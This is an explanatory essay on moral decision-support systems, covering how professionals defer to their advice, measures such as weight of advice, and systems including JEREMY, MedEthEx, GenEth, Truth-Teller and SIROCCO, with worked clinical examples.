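# How moral decision-support systems are built and whether professionals defer to them

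## Moral advice systems and what it means to defer to one

A moral decision-support system is a computer system that advises a person on a moral decision but leaves the choice to them. The intended user is usually a professional who is accountable for the result, such as a doctor advising a family on whether to keep treating a dying relative, or a member of a hospital ethics committee, which staff consult about hard cases. Similar systems could help an engineer whose client wants to conceal a safety fault, or a lawyer who learns from a client about a planned crime. In *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, Meier and Hein (2023) propose that medical students could also use their hospital system, as could patients or relatives whose cases seem too minor for a committee.

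Automated support has so far affected ethical decisions in the clinic less than it has radiology or pathology, according to *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anaesthesiologists and internists. But the idea of supporting ethical decisions with software is decades old, and much of the early work comes from the discipline of information systems, which studies how organisations use software. Tridle, Chen and Zand (1995), in *Building expert critics for ethical issue testing*, examined how to add ethical checks to "expert critics", programs that search for faults in a person's solution. *Incorporating an ethical perspective into problem formulation* (2005) argued that how designers frame a problem is an ethical matter, because large organisations rely on decision-support software that affects more and more people. Mathieson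 (2007), in *Towards a Design Science of Ethical Decision Support*, focused on users, who may want to be ethical without having worked out what that means for them or how to act on it. A well-designed system could help them reach a decision that reflects their own values.

Moral advice systems differ from machines that decide alone. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, want autonomous machines to follow explicit principles, settled by a consensus of ethicists, without a person deciding whether to act on them. The two kinds of system share many techniques. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, list the danger of harmful behaviour by increasingly autonomous machines first among their reasons for making ethics computable. Some systems divide moral decisions between machine and person. *Agent Allocation of Moral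 Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* describes a simulated firefighting task with 72 participants, in which an artificial agent made the less morally sensitive decisions and passed the more sensitive ones to its human partner. Moral trust and agreement were higher with the less autonomous version of the agent.

A machine that decides alone can be judged by whether its decisions are good, but judging one that gives advice also requires knowing what people do with the advice. If every user follows it without checking it, the system is in effect deciding alone.

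### Where the advice comes from

Designers can write moral principles into a program, which then applies them to the facts the user enters. These principles are often prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them in the situation.

Other programs compare the user's dilemma with dilemmas that experts have selected and described, usually with an agreed resolution. The program retrieves the most similar cases so that the user can see how people resolved them.

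Meier and Hein combine principles with cases. They start from principlism, Beauchamp and Childress's approach to medical ethics, which is based on beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for autonomy, and justice. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the output is close to the answer attached to each training case.

A system can also learn from recorded judgements, which are people's moral choices or verdicts, stored as data. Researchers often collect them through a choice experiment, in which people make choices in a series of invented scenarios so that a statistician can estimate how much weight they give each factor.

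Language models learn to predict the next word by training on very large amounts of text. The user describes the dilemma in ordinary language and gets advice in ordinary language, usually with reasons.

### Surgery or comfort care

Necrotizing enterocolitis (NEC) is a severe bowel disease that mainly affects babies born very early. Conservative treatment fails in about a third of cases, and the baby will then die without an emergency operation within hours or days of falling ill. Ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues (2021) report in *BAIT* that mortality around the time of surgery can reach 50%, and that long-term problems after it, such as impaired brain development or trouble with the gut, occur in over 75%.

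Suppose a girl born at 26 weeks, weighing 800 grams, falls ill in her second week of life, and imaging confirms a hole in her bowel. Her parents are unsure what to do. The team (a neonatologist, a paediatric surgeon and an anaesthetist) must recommend either surgery or comfort care, which means palliative care that ends in her death. Two senior neonatologists and two senior paediatric surgeons defined the decision this way for a study by van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues (2023), *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis*. They took it as given that the baby needs surgery to survive, so the open question is whether surgery is still in her interest.

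Medical facts alone can't settle what the team should recommend. Two doctors can agree on a patient's odds of surviving the operation and of serious disability afterwards, yet recommend different things because one gives more weight to the chance of survival and the other to what she would have to endure. Moral judgement also enters earlier, in how the case is described. Van Varsseveld and colleagues deliberately worded some of the factors in their scenarios as conclusions, such as a brain ultrasound that shows a "good prognosis" rather than an absence of bleeding. They did so because doctors reason with such conclusions in practice, and because they wanted to capture the subjective side of the decision. A doctor who enters "good prognosis" into such a system has therefore already done some of the judging before it gives any advice.

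### What experts would do and what the user should do

For this same dilemma, ten Broeke and colleagues built a model from the recorded choices of doctors. Unusually, it outputs the probability that an expert, drawn at random from the group whose choices went into the model, would recommend surgery for a patient with a given profile. In one example, that probability is 18%. In a sample output from the later study by van Varsseveld and colleagues, who drew on experts from across the Netherlands, it is 95% for a different patient.

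These are descriptive outputs, meaning statements of what some group would decide. A prescriptive output, such as "recommend surgery", is a statement of what the user should decide. Ten Broeke and colleagues make this distinction themselves, writing that clinical guidelines concern what the individual expert "should" do, while the model concerns what the pool of experts "would" do, and that the two can exist side by side. Van Varsseveld and colleagues likewise grant that their technique does not dictate which choice is best.

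The 95% is the share of experts who would choose surgery, not the baby's chance of survival or the probability that surgery is the right choice. Experts can agree because the case is clear, but also because they trained in the same hospitals and picked up the same habits. To conclude from the figure that she should operate, a doctor needs a further premise, such as that these experts tend to get such decisions right, or that a baby's fate should not depend on who happens to be on duty that night. Both premises are reasonable but open to dispute, and neither is part of the system's output. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether one should ever adopt a moral view on someone else's word.

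The wording of an output does not always reveal which type it is. Meier and Hein's algorithm produces a recommendation for or against a medical intervention, which is prescriptive in form. But its labels came from cases that had gone before clinical ethics committees, whose decisions, Meier and Hein say, cannot count as morally objective. They aim to replicate as closely as possible what ethical advisory bodies typically recommend. The output is therefore a prediction of what a committee would recommend, worded as advice about what should be done, and a user who does not know how the system learned cannot tell.

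Some prescriptive outputs are also conditional on values that someone supplies. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* proposes software that would act as a trusted moral expert, better informed than any human adviser. The software would work from moral criteria it is given, and it would be consistent in that the same request would produce the same advice whenever the criteria and relevant facts were the same. Its "you should" therefore means "you should, given these values", which is of limited use to someone who is unsure which values to choose.

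### Three doctors and one output

Suppose three doctors, Bakker, Smit and Visser, are looking after the girl with NEC. Each leans towards comfort care, then reads that 80% of experts would recommend surgery for a baby with her profile, with the brain ultrasound marked as a factor in favour.

Bakker is surprised by the ultrasound, because she had read it as a poor sign. She opens the images again and sees that she had misjudged them. The outlook for the girl's brain is better than she had thought, so surgery now seems right to Bakker, and she recommends it. Smit changes her recommendation to surgery without rechecking anything, because she reasons that so many colleagues are unlikely to be wrong. Visser still thinks comfort care would be better for the girl, but he recommends surgery because his hospital requires its doctors to follow the output.

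All three relied on the system. Reliance is the observable effect of advice on a user's decision, and all three switched from comfort care to surgery. The advice produced this change in different ways. Bakker was persuaded, because she came to see for herself a reason that supports surgery and would keep her view even if the system were no longer available. Smit deferred. Deference means adopting a judgement because the adviser gave it, without seeing for oneself the reasons that support it. Visser complied, which means he did what the output called for without adopting a new judgement.

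Trust, by contrast, is a user's attitude that a system can be depended on. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on human decisions with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) separate this attitude from the behaviour of relying on a system, and point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. That is Visser's position. Conversely, a doctor may trust the system but never show any reliance on it, because she had reached the same answer before she looked.

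Smit could defer to the 80% in two ways that would look the same to an observer. She might treat it as one weighty consideration, set it against the parents' doubts and her own unease, and narrowly decide on surgery. She would be deferring, since she has not seen what about this baby favors an operation, but she would still be weighing reasons. Or she might stop thinking about the baby as soon as she sees the figure. She would then be treating the output as authoritative, which means letting it settle the question in place of her own weighing of the reasons.

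Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other available evidence should have corrected it. Smit's change of mind would be an example if a junior colleague had mistakenly entered the ultrasound as "good prognosis" while the correct report was in the file. Deference counts as automation bias only when the person ignores such evidence, as she would have here.

The wider research on AI advice may only partly apply to moral advice. That research increasingly aims at what Raees and Papangelis call appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. These definitions work well for a misread scan, but the choice between surgery and comfort care often has no established correct answer to score people against. An experimenter who supplies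 one has taken a side in the dilemma. The participants also tend to be unsuitable for studying how professionals respond to advice, since 20 of the 22 studies in the review used novices and only two used people with relevant expertise.

A person can also accept a recommendation without accepting the reasons given for it. Smit, for example, could accept surgery and still think that every factor the system marked in its favour was irrelevant. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 online volunteers a questionnaire about their values and then showed them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the decision that the volunteer's values favoured, for the reasons the volunteer would give. Another recommended the same decision for different reasons, and the third argued from the volunteer's own values to the opposite decision.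 When the volunteers chose whom to ask for advice, they picked the third adviser most often, in 40% of choices, about ten percentage points more than the adviser that matched only the decision. This preference weakened when they imagined giving the advisers new tasks, and the share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% for consultation to 38% for letting one act on their behalf. The volunteers were lay people saying whom they would consult, so the study measured their attitudes and did not test whose advice would have changed their decisions. Even so, the result is evidence against treating agreement with a recommendation as agreement with the reasoning behind it.

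### Weight of advice

Researchers who want to put a number on reliance mostly use a set-up called the judge-advisor system. A person (the judge) makes an estimate, receives someone else's estimate or a computer's, and may then revise. The most common measure in such studies, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

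Suppose Smit first rates the case for surgery at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. After seeing the system's rating of 80, she revises hers to 60. She has moved 20 of the 40 points between her first rating and the system's, so the weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40 and 1 if she had moved to 80.

The measure can fall below 0 or above 1. If she reacted against the advice and dropped to 30, the result would be −0.25, and if she overshot to 90, it would be 1.25. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. With advice of 42, a small move from 40 to 45 gives a weight of 2.5. With advice of exactly 40, the denominator is zero, so the measure is undefined for everyone who agreed with the system from the start. Averages can also mislead, because a group in which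 half the doctors ignore the advice and half adopt it outright has the same mean, 0.5, as a group in which every doctor moves halfway.

The weight-of-advice formula does not work for yes-or-no recommendations. For those, researchers can instead measure how often people abandon their first answer for the system's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. To get a weight of advice for the newborn dilemma, an experimenter has to ask for a rating, and the system has to rate the same thing. An output such as "80% of experts would recommend surgery" does not meet this requirement, because it is a share of people, whereas Smit's 40 is the strength of her own view. Subtracting one from the other treats a descriptive output as if it were prescriptive.

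Even a clean measurement of how far people move toward advice doesn't show why they moved, and papers interpret the same ratio differently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, cites a mean of about 0.54 among general practitioners who received AI assessments of cancer risk. It interprets this as a moderate anchoring effect, a bias in which merely seeing a number pulls later estimates toward it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* instead converts a weight w into w / (1 − w), the precision a person attributes to the advice relative to their own first estimate. On that reading, 0.54 becomes roughly 1.2, and the same doctors would be reasonably treating the AI as slightly better informed than they are.

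The three doctors illustrate the same difficulty. Suppose each starts at 40, reads a rating of 80 and ends at 60, which gives all three a score of 0.5. Bakker moves because of what she saw on the scan, Smit because of where the rating came from, and Visser because hospital rules allow a gap of at most twenty points.

One way to study why professionals follow a system's advice is to vary whether the system explains it. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, physicians estimated the survival chances of critically ill patients, and the system's advice influenced them significantly. The weight they gave the advice did not differ between a system that explained its output and one that did not. Deference would explain this result, but so would a lack of time to read the explanation (the study concerned rapid triage), or an explanation that convinced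 some physicians and put others off. The finding also may not carry over to moral advice, because survival is a matter of fact.

A more direct test would be to withdraw the advice. The experimenter would tell the doctors afterwards that the rating of 80 belonged to another patient, and ask each of them to rate the case again in private. Bakker should stay near 60, because the scan has not changed. Smit should move back towards 40, because she has lost her only reason for changing her rating. Visser will also answer 40, which was his opinion throughout, so only a private rating taken before the correction would distinguish him from Smit.

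## Writing moral rules and principles into a system

A designer who writes moral principles into a program has to choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict. The simplest solution is to use only one principle, which avoids conflicts. Anderson and colleagues began this way, with hedonistic act utilitarianism. On this theory, the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally.

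### Adding up pleasure

Jeremy Bentham, one of the theory's founders, called the method "moral arithmetic". For each action open to the user, the full sum runs over every person the action affects:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The program JEREMY scores each action by the pleasure or displeasure it is likely to cause. The user names each person the action affects and roughly estimates how pleasant the result would be for them and how likely it is. To simplify the input, the program leaves out how long the feeling would last. JEREMY converts the first estimate into a score from −2 to 2, with negative scores for displeasure, and the second into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products. The action with the highest total counts as the right one, and tied actions are equally right.

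Suppose a patient does not want his three children to learn his diagnosis, and his doctor wonders whether to tell them anyway. The patient would very likely be very upset, which scores −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. Each child would very likely be somewhat relieved to know, which scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, or 2.4 for all three. Telling them scores 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8. If silence leaves everyone as they are, it scores 0, so the program recommends telling them. With two children the options tie, and with one the program recommends silence.

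Duration could reverse this, so a simplification meant to save the user some typing can change the outcome. If the children's relief lasts one day and their father's distress lasts thirty days, telling them scores 2.4 − 48 = −45.6.

Anderson and colleagues thought a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person, since people tend to estimate instead of calculating, favour those close to them and overlook options. They abandoned the theory because most ethicists think it gives wrong answers. For example, it could permit killing one person to save five. The patient's case shows a milder form of the same fault, because each additional curious relative weakens his claim to confidentiality.

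Anderson and colleagues turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who proposed seven prima facie duties: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, justice, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Ross gave no method for resolving conflicts between these duties beyond using one's intuition. They objected that people could then justify whatever they felt like doing by calling the duty that favoured it the weightiest. They designed their next program to supply a method for resolving such conflicts.

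### Learning a rule from four refusals

MedEthEx advises on one type of dilemma. A health professional has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has refused it, and the professional must decide whether to accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind.

The program uses three of the four duties in principlism, leaving out justice. For avoiding harm, an action scores from −2 (it will probably cause severe harm that could have been prevented) to +2 (it will probably prevent severe harm). The score for doing good uses the same range and measures the action's effect on the patient's quality of life. Autonomy has three possible scores. Trying again after the patient refuses gets −1, accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous gets +1, and accepting a fully autonomous one gets +2. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands enough and is sufficiently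 free of outside pressure and of internal obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

The verdict depends on the difference between the two actions' scores. The table shows the four cases that Anderson and colleagues used for training, with the score for trying again minus the score for accepting. They took the verdicts from the views of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and of their project's ethicist.

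| What the patient refuses, and why | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, on long-standing religious grounds | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| Medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of an untrue rumour | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
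| Simple surgery for a disfiguring growth on his face, apparently out of depression | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

The program turns these verdicts into a rule for when one action is preferable to another. It uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical conditions that fit a set of examples. Each case supplies a correct ordering of the two actions, and swapping them supplies an incorrect one. The program starts with the most general rule possible, which accepts every ordering because it treats every action as preferable to every other. It then tightens the rule by setting minimum differences for the duties until the rule accepts no incorrect orderings. If tightening also excludes a correct ordering, the program adds an alternative set of conditions that allows it.

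In the antibiotic case, the correct ordering puts accepting above trying again, with differences of −4 for harm, −4 for benefit and +3 for autonomy. The reverse ordering does better on both harm and benefit, so any minimum for either that admits the correct ordering also admits the reverse. The minimum therefore has to be for autonomy. The program requires at least +3, because a minimum of +2 would also admit the wrong answer to the chemotherapy case, where accepting is better on autonomy by exactly 2.

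After all four cases, the learned rule prefers one action to another if at least one of these holds:

- it is better on autonomy by at least 3
- it is worse by no more than 1 on avoiding harm, 3 on doing good and 1 on autonomy
- it is better on avoiding harm by at least 1, and worse on autonomy by no more than 2
- it is better on doing good by at least 3, and worse on autonomy by no more than 2

Anderson and colleagues state the principle that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would even slightly violate the duty to avoid harm or severely violate the duty to do good.

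A new patient might have slightly raised blood pressure and refuse tablets because a neighbour told her, wrongly, that they cause dementia. Without the tablets she will probably suffer some damage to her arteries, but taking them will not make her feel any better. Trying again to persuade her scores +1, 0 and −1, and accepting her refusal scores −1, 0 and +1, so the differences are +2, 0 and −2. The program recommends trying again because that is better on avoiding harm and worse on autonomy by no more than 2. If she had understood the risk and just not wanted to take a tablet every day, her refusal would have been fully autonomous, and the program would have recommended accepting it.

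### How much the program learned

This dilemma has 18 possible cases, because the harm at stake can be none, some or severe, the benefit likewise, and the refusal either fully autonomous or not. The rule's correct answers in all 14 untrained cases are only modest evidence of generalisation, because 12 of them follow from the training verdicts by common sense. If a doctor should accept an autonomous refusal even when the patient will die, she should also accept one when less is at stake, which settles eight cases. Similar reasoning settles four more.

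In the two remaining cases, a refusal that is not fully autonomous would lead to some harm or severe harm, but the patient would forgo no other benefit. The case of the woman with raised blood pressure is one of them. A different rule also fits all four training verdicts. Under that rule, the doctor should try again when a refusal is not fully autonomous and the differences for harm and benefit add up to at least 4. Her differences add up to 2, so the doctor should accept her refusal.

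MedEthEx reaches its answer because it favours conditions that mention as few duties as possible, a bias Anderson and colleagues acknowledge in their implementation. They also present the learned principle as support for Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them. The training cases do not support that view, because the rival rule fits them too and treats harm and benefit alike. Any support has to come from ethicists agreeing with the program about patients like her.

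Anderson and colleagues chose logical conditions over a simple weight for each duty because they thought weights could not express how the duties relate. Two of the training cases prove them right, at least on their scale. Let h, b and a be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The chemotherapy verdict requires 2h + 2b > 2a, or equivalently 4h + 4b > 4a. The antibiotic verdict requires 4h + 4b < 3a. No positive weights satisfy both. The result depends on the scoring, though. The contradiction would disappear if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 5 points higher on autonomy than trying again, instead of 3, and nothing in medical ethics fixes the difference at 3.

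### GenEth and its test against ethicists

The designers of MedEthEx had to fix the duties and scales in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe its successor, *GenEth*, as a general ethical dilemma analyzer. An ethicist using it builds up the duties and scales case by case. She enters a dilemma, names the morally relevant features and gives the verdict, and the program infers a duty to maximise or minimise each feature. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program flags a contradiction. She must then name a feature that distinguishes the cases or allow finer degrees of an existing one.

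In one example, GenEth learned a rule from six cases for a car that can take control from its driver. The rule has five conditions, any of which is enough to make one action preferable to another. One condition is that the action does better at keeping the car in its lane, and another is that it does better at preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child. Under the rule, taking control is preferable to leaving the driver alone because it would keep the car in its lane, but leaving the driver alone is also preferable to taking control because it would protect the child.

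Anderson and Anderson accept that six cases cannot cover everything, and they expect more cases to refine the rule. Adding the swerving driver as a case would force a revision, but someone would have to think of that case first.

GenEth's developers evaluated it by comparing its answers with those of ethicists, a method they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances (88%), and on every question, a majority gave the same answer as the program.

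These figures overstate how well the program did. About 60% of the questions were training cases, which the rule was built to fit. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four disagreed with it on 3, 3, 4 and 7 questions, so they agreed with it in 95 of 112 cases, or 85%. That is still high and suggests that the rules are not idiosyncratic.

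Disagreement was greatest over refused treatment, the dilemma for which the same researchers had built MedEthEx. Anderson and Anderson find this tolerable because an autonomous machine is unlikely to be used in such a sensitive area, but a system that advises doctors would be used there. The researchers also suggest that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant ethical features would raise agreement. It probably would, but it would also tell the ethicists which features to consider, and choosing those features is a large part of the judgement the test is supposed to examine.

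Testing a moral program by how well it matches people is open to a more basic objection. Wright (2022), in *A Lesson From AI*, summarises a paper by Génova, Moreno Pelayo and González Martín, who deny that ethics is an imitation game. A perfect score would show that the program reproduces what the ethicists it is compared with think, which is a reason to follow it only if they are right.

### Exceptions to a simple rule

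A rule learned from prima facie duties may not allow exceptions, even though the duties themselves do. MedEthEx recommends accepting every fully autonomous refusal of treatment, even from a man with a contagious infection, because its scores cover only harm to the patient. Many doctors would want to talk to him again before he went home, where he could infect his family.

An online experiment on cutting in line suggests how hard it would be to write all such exceptions down. Researchers recruited 407 people and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. The 25 short stories were set at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, and after each one participants answered whether it was acceptable for someone to skip the queue, for example to ask the deli cashier for a new spoon. Approval varied by degrees from story to story. If everyone had applied the rule "no cutting", nearly all the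 answers would have been no. If everyone had also made an exception for people who don't want the main service, such as the person asking for a spoon, the stories would have split cleanly into acceptable and unacceptable.

The participants also estimated how the cutting would affect the people involved, and what would happen if it were always allowed. The worse they expected the effects to be, the less likely they were to approve. Their verdicts were most closely related to their estimates of what would happen if cutting were always allowed, and the benefit to the person cutting made little difference. People seem to treat the rule as a rough summary of the reasons behind it, and go back to those reasons when a case is unusual.

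The experiment does not prove that each person reasons so flexibly. A 60% approval rate could come from 301 people who all weigh the consequences, or from two groups that follow different strict rules. Lay people's tolerance for queue-jumpers may also be a poor guide to hospitals, where a rule can be valuable because it stops tired staff from making exceptions. Still, the participants could judge stories that were new to them, while a program can only apply the conditions it has.

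### Weighting several moral theories

MedEthEx and GenEth both need experts who agree on the training cases. If the experts disagree because they hold different moral theories, a designer could pick one theory, as Anderson and colleagues did for JEREMY, but the system's advice would then depend entirely on that theory being right.

Designers can instead build in moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral view is right, which can persist even when all the facts are known. LessWrong's *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of a technology that would let more people live on another planet, with slightly lower well-being than on Earth. Someone who wants the highest total well-being would welcome it, while someone who wants the highest average would not. In *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, Bogosian (2017) argues that designers should respond to such disagreement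 by making machines fundamentally uncertain about morality, and describes a computational framework for doing so.

In the simplest form of this approach, each moral theory gets a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. The program multiplies an action's value under each theory by the credence in that theory, then adds the results.

Take the man who refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds, and suppose there are only two theories. A welfare theory values trying again at 8 and accepting at 2. An autonomy theory values trying again at 1 and accepting at 6. With a credence of 0.6 in the welfare theory and 0.4 in the autonomy theory:

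try again = 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2

accept = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6

The program recommends trying again. If the credence in the welfare theory fell below about 0.45, it would recommend accepting. The recommendation therefore depends on a credence that someone has to supply, and it is unclear what would make one value better than another. A weather forecaster's 60% chance of rain can be checked against how often it rains after such forecasts, but there is no similar record for moral theories.

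*Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) takes an empirical approach to moral uncertainty, modeling the moral differences within a society as a small number of classes of people, each with distinct moral preferences. This replaces guesswork with data, but the data only describe people's preferences. If 60% of people fall into the welfare class, it does not follow that the welfare theory has a 60% chance of being right. A designer could justify using the percentages by assuming that a public system should reflect the public's views, but that is the kind of moral claim the program was supposed to treat as uncertain.

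Even perfect credences would not settle which option to recommend, because the theories may not share a scale. Multiplying the autonomy theory's values by three gives 3 and 18. The theory still ranks accepting higher, in the same proportion, but the totals are now 6.0 for trying again and 8.4 for accepting, so the recommendation changes to accepting. *Decision making under moral uncertainty* (Sepielli, 2018) discusses both difficulties as serious worries for treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty. It adds a third worry, that people can also be uncertain about what to do when they are morally uncertain. Assigning credences to ways of combining theories would raise the same question again.

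A defender of Bogosian's approach can reply that refusing to assign credences does not avoid the problem. Building JEREMY on utilitarianism alone amounts to giving that theory a credence of 1, which is harder to defend than 0.6. This reply seems right, and it is a good reason to state the credences openly. But it does not show that any particular credences are correct, so a user who sees "try again, 5.2 to 3.6" should not take the decimals as a sign of precision about ethics.

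### What the user can challenge

A doctor using MedEthEx answers questions about her patient, and the interface turns her answers into scores. She then receives the preferable action with a justification. GenEth can also identify which condition of the rule determined its decision and trace that condition to the training cases behind it. Anderson and Anderson regard this as a major advantage over statistical methods such as support vector machines, whose models they say offer almost no explanation.

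Written rules are easier to criticise than a model that consists of thousands of numbers. Anyone who reads the conditions can see the problem with the swerving driver before any car is on the road. To find the same problem in the model, someone would have to happen to try the right test case. It is less clear how much this advantage helps a doctor deciding about a single patient.

For the woman who refuses blood-pressure tablets, the system recommends that the doctor try again to persuade her, because the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to harm. The doctor can weigh that reasoning for herself, which she couldn't do with a recommendation alone. But the judgment that the refusal is not fully autonomous came from the doctor's own answers, and changing it would reverse the recommendation. Most patients have some mistaken beliefs about their medicines, and the rule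 doesn't specify how mistaken they must be. It looks clear partly because the doctor has to answer that question, the hardest one, before the rule can be applied.

If she asks where the rule came from, she can trace the relevant condition to the case of the man who refused chemotherapy because he had convinced himself that he had no cancer. He stood to lose months of life as well as suffer harm, whereas the only benefit her patient stands to lose is the protection itself, so his case does not settle hers. The rival rule, which also fits all four training cases, would give the opposite advice. The trace does not show her that another rule fits equally well, and she would have to work through the training cases herself to discover it.

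The doctor is more likely to notice what the rule leaves out. The scores don't reflect how often she has already raised the subject, so if the woman refuses again for the same reason, the system will again recommend trying once more, even after the tenth refusal. Adding a feature for earlier attempts would let GenEth distinguish the first refusal from the tenth, but that is a job for the ethicist who trains the system, not the doctor who uses it.

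## Comparing a new dilemma with curated cases

A doctor who traces a learned rule back to a training case can see how the patient in that case differs from her own. Some programs leave out the rule and give the user cases to compare.

Casuistry is the method of judging a new case by its similarity to cases whose answers are already settled. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, connect its revival in medical ethics with Carson Strong and with Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who published *The Abuse of Casuistry* in 1988. In Strong's version, the reasoner lists the principles and professional duties that bear on the problem, the available options, and the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. For each option she finds a paradigm, a real or invented case in which that option would be justified, and names the principle that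 justifies it there. She then asks which paradigm her case most resembles.

In *Principles and Particularity*, Arras gives the example of a hospital patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis who keeps leaving his room to wander the corridors. The staff wonder whether they may lock him in. A paradigm for leaving him alone could be a patient with a broken arm who likes to walk about. A paradigm for locking him in could be a patient who knows he has a deadly infection and tries to get onto a crowded ward. The tuberculosis patient is as dangerous as the second patient, but nothing suggests that he means to infect anyone, so the staff have to decide how much intention matters.

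Someone who starts from principles would ask whether avoiding harm outweighs respect for autonomy here. Arras distinguishes two one-way views of how principles relate to cases. On the first, principles determine what to think about each case. On the second, they only summarise judgements people have already made. Casuistry is closer to the second view, so when a principle conflicts with a clear case, the principle has to change. Arras also describes a two-way view, on which principles and judgements about cases can correct each other. In practice the methods overlap, because applying a principle takes judgement. Beauchamp, who defends the principle-based approach, accepts that principles leave considerable room for judgement about individual cases and does not consider this a flaw.

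A casuistic program keeps its cases and presents them when the user has a decision to make, instead of turning them into a rule as MedEthEx does.

### Truth-Teller

Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In one, a young lawyer called Victor wonders whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In the other, Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months over the age limit.

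Someone first has to encode each story as a network of people, relationships, possible actions and reasons for each action. Truth-Teller then matches reasons across the two stories. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and Terry's opponents have a right to a game played by the rules. Truth-Teller classifies both as forms of fairness, one of its four most general reasons (the others are veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm). Terry's reason to set the children an example of honesty has no counterpart in Victor's case.

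Next, the program compares the strength of the matched reasons. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical. It is also stronger if it rates higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and lower on none. The two fairness reasons are equally critical, altruistic and principled, but a lawyer owes his client more trust and duty than a coach owes the other teams, so Victor's reason is stronger. If Victor's reason had been selfish, it would have rated higher on duty but lower on altruism, and neither reason would have been stronger. The program leaves such comparisons open instead of fixing how much duty makes up for how much selfishness.

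Finally, Truth-Teller selects the similarities and differences worth presenting and describes them in English. For Victor and Terry, it gives arguments both ways. Victor has the stronger reason to tell the truth because his client trusts him. Terry has the stronger reason because children may learn from him, because his team probably gains little from his silence, and because his motives are purely unselfish, whereas Victor may also hope to win the client's goodwill. When the program compares Victor with Josh, whom a murderer has asked for a woman's address, it reports that the dilemmas are difficult to compare because only Josh's involves a threat to someone's life.

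Comparing the two cases could settle what Victor should do only if Terry's case were already settled. If everyone agreed that Terry must speak up, and Victor's reasons for honesty were at least as strong in every respect, Victor would have to speak up too. But each man's reasons are stronger in some respects, so Victor would still have to decide even if everyone agreed about Terry.

Five ethicists graded 20 comparisons written by the program, mixed with two written by people, as they would grade undergraduates' short answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, the program's texts averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. The human texts averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8, although two of the program's texts scored higher than one of the human texts on all three measures. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that two human texts are too few for a proper comparison, and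 that these texts dealt with different pairs of cases. One of the five graders was Strong, whose procedure the program was meant to support.

Several graders objected that the program's output never included "what if" questions. This seems a serious gap in an adviser. For example, Victor might be able to bring in an experienced colleague, and that option could matter more to his client than any comparison of his situation with a baseball coach's.

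### Finding the right precedent

Truth-Teller compares the two cases it is given, but a professional with a dilemma may not know which earlier cases are relevant. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) set up its Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to give opinions on how the engineers' code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. Engineers now have more than 650 of these opinions to search.

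*Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) describes a program, SIROCCO, that retrieves such rulings, together with provisions of the code, to help engineers and students analyse a new case. Users must enter the case in a limited language designed for describing ethics cases rather than in ordinary prose, and a web tool helps them use that language consistently. Because two engineers may describe the same events differently and so receive different precedents, McLaren and Ashley tested how sensitive the first phase of retrieval was to small changes in the description.

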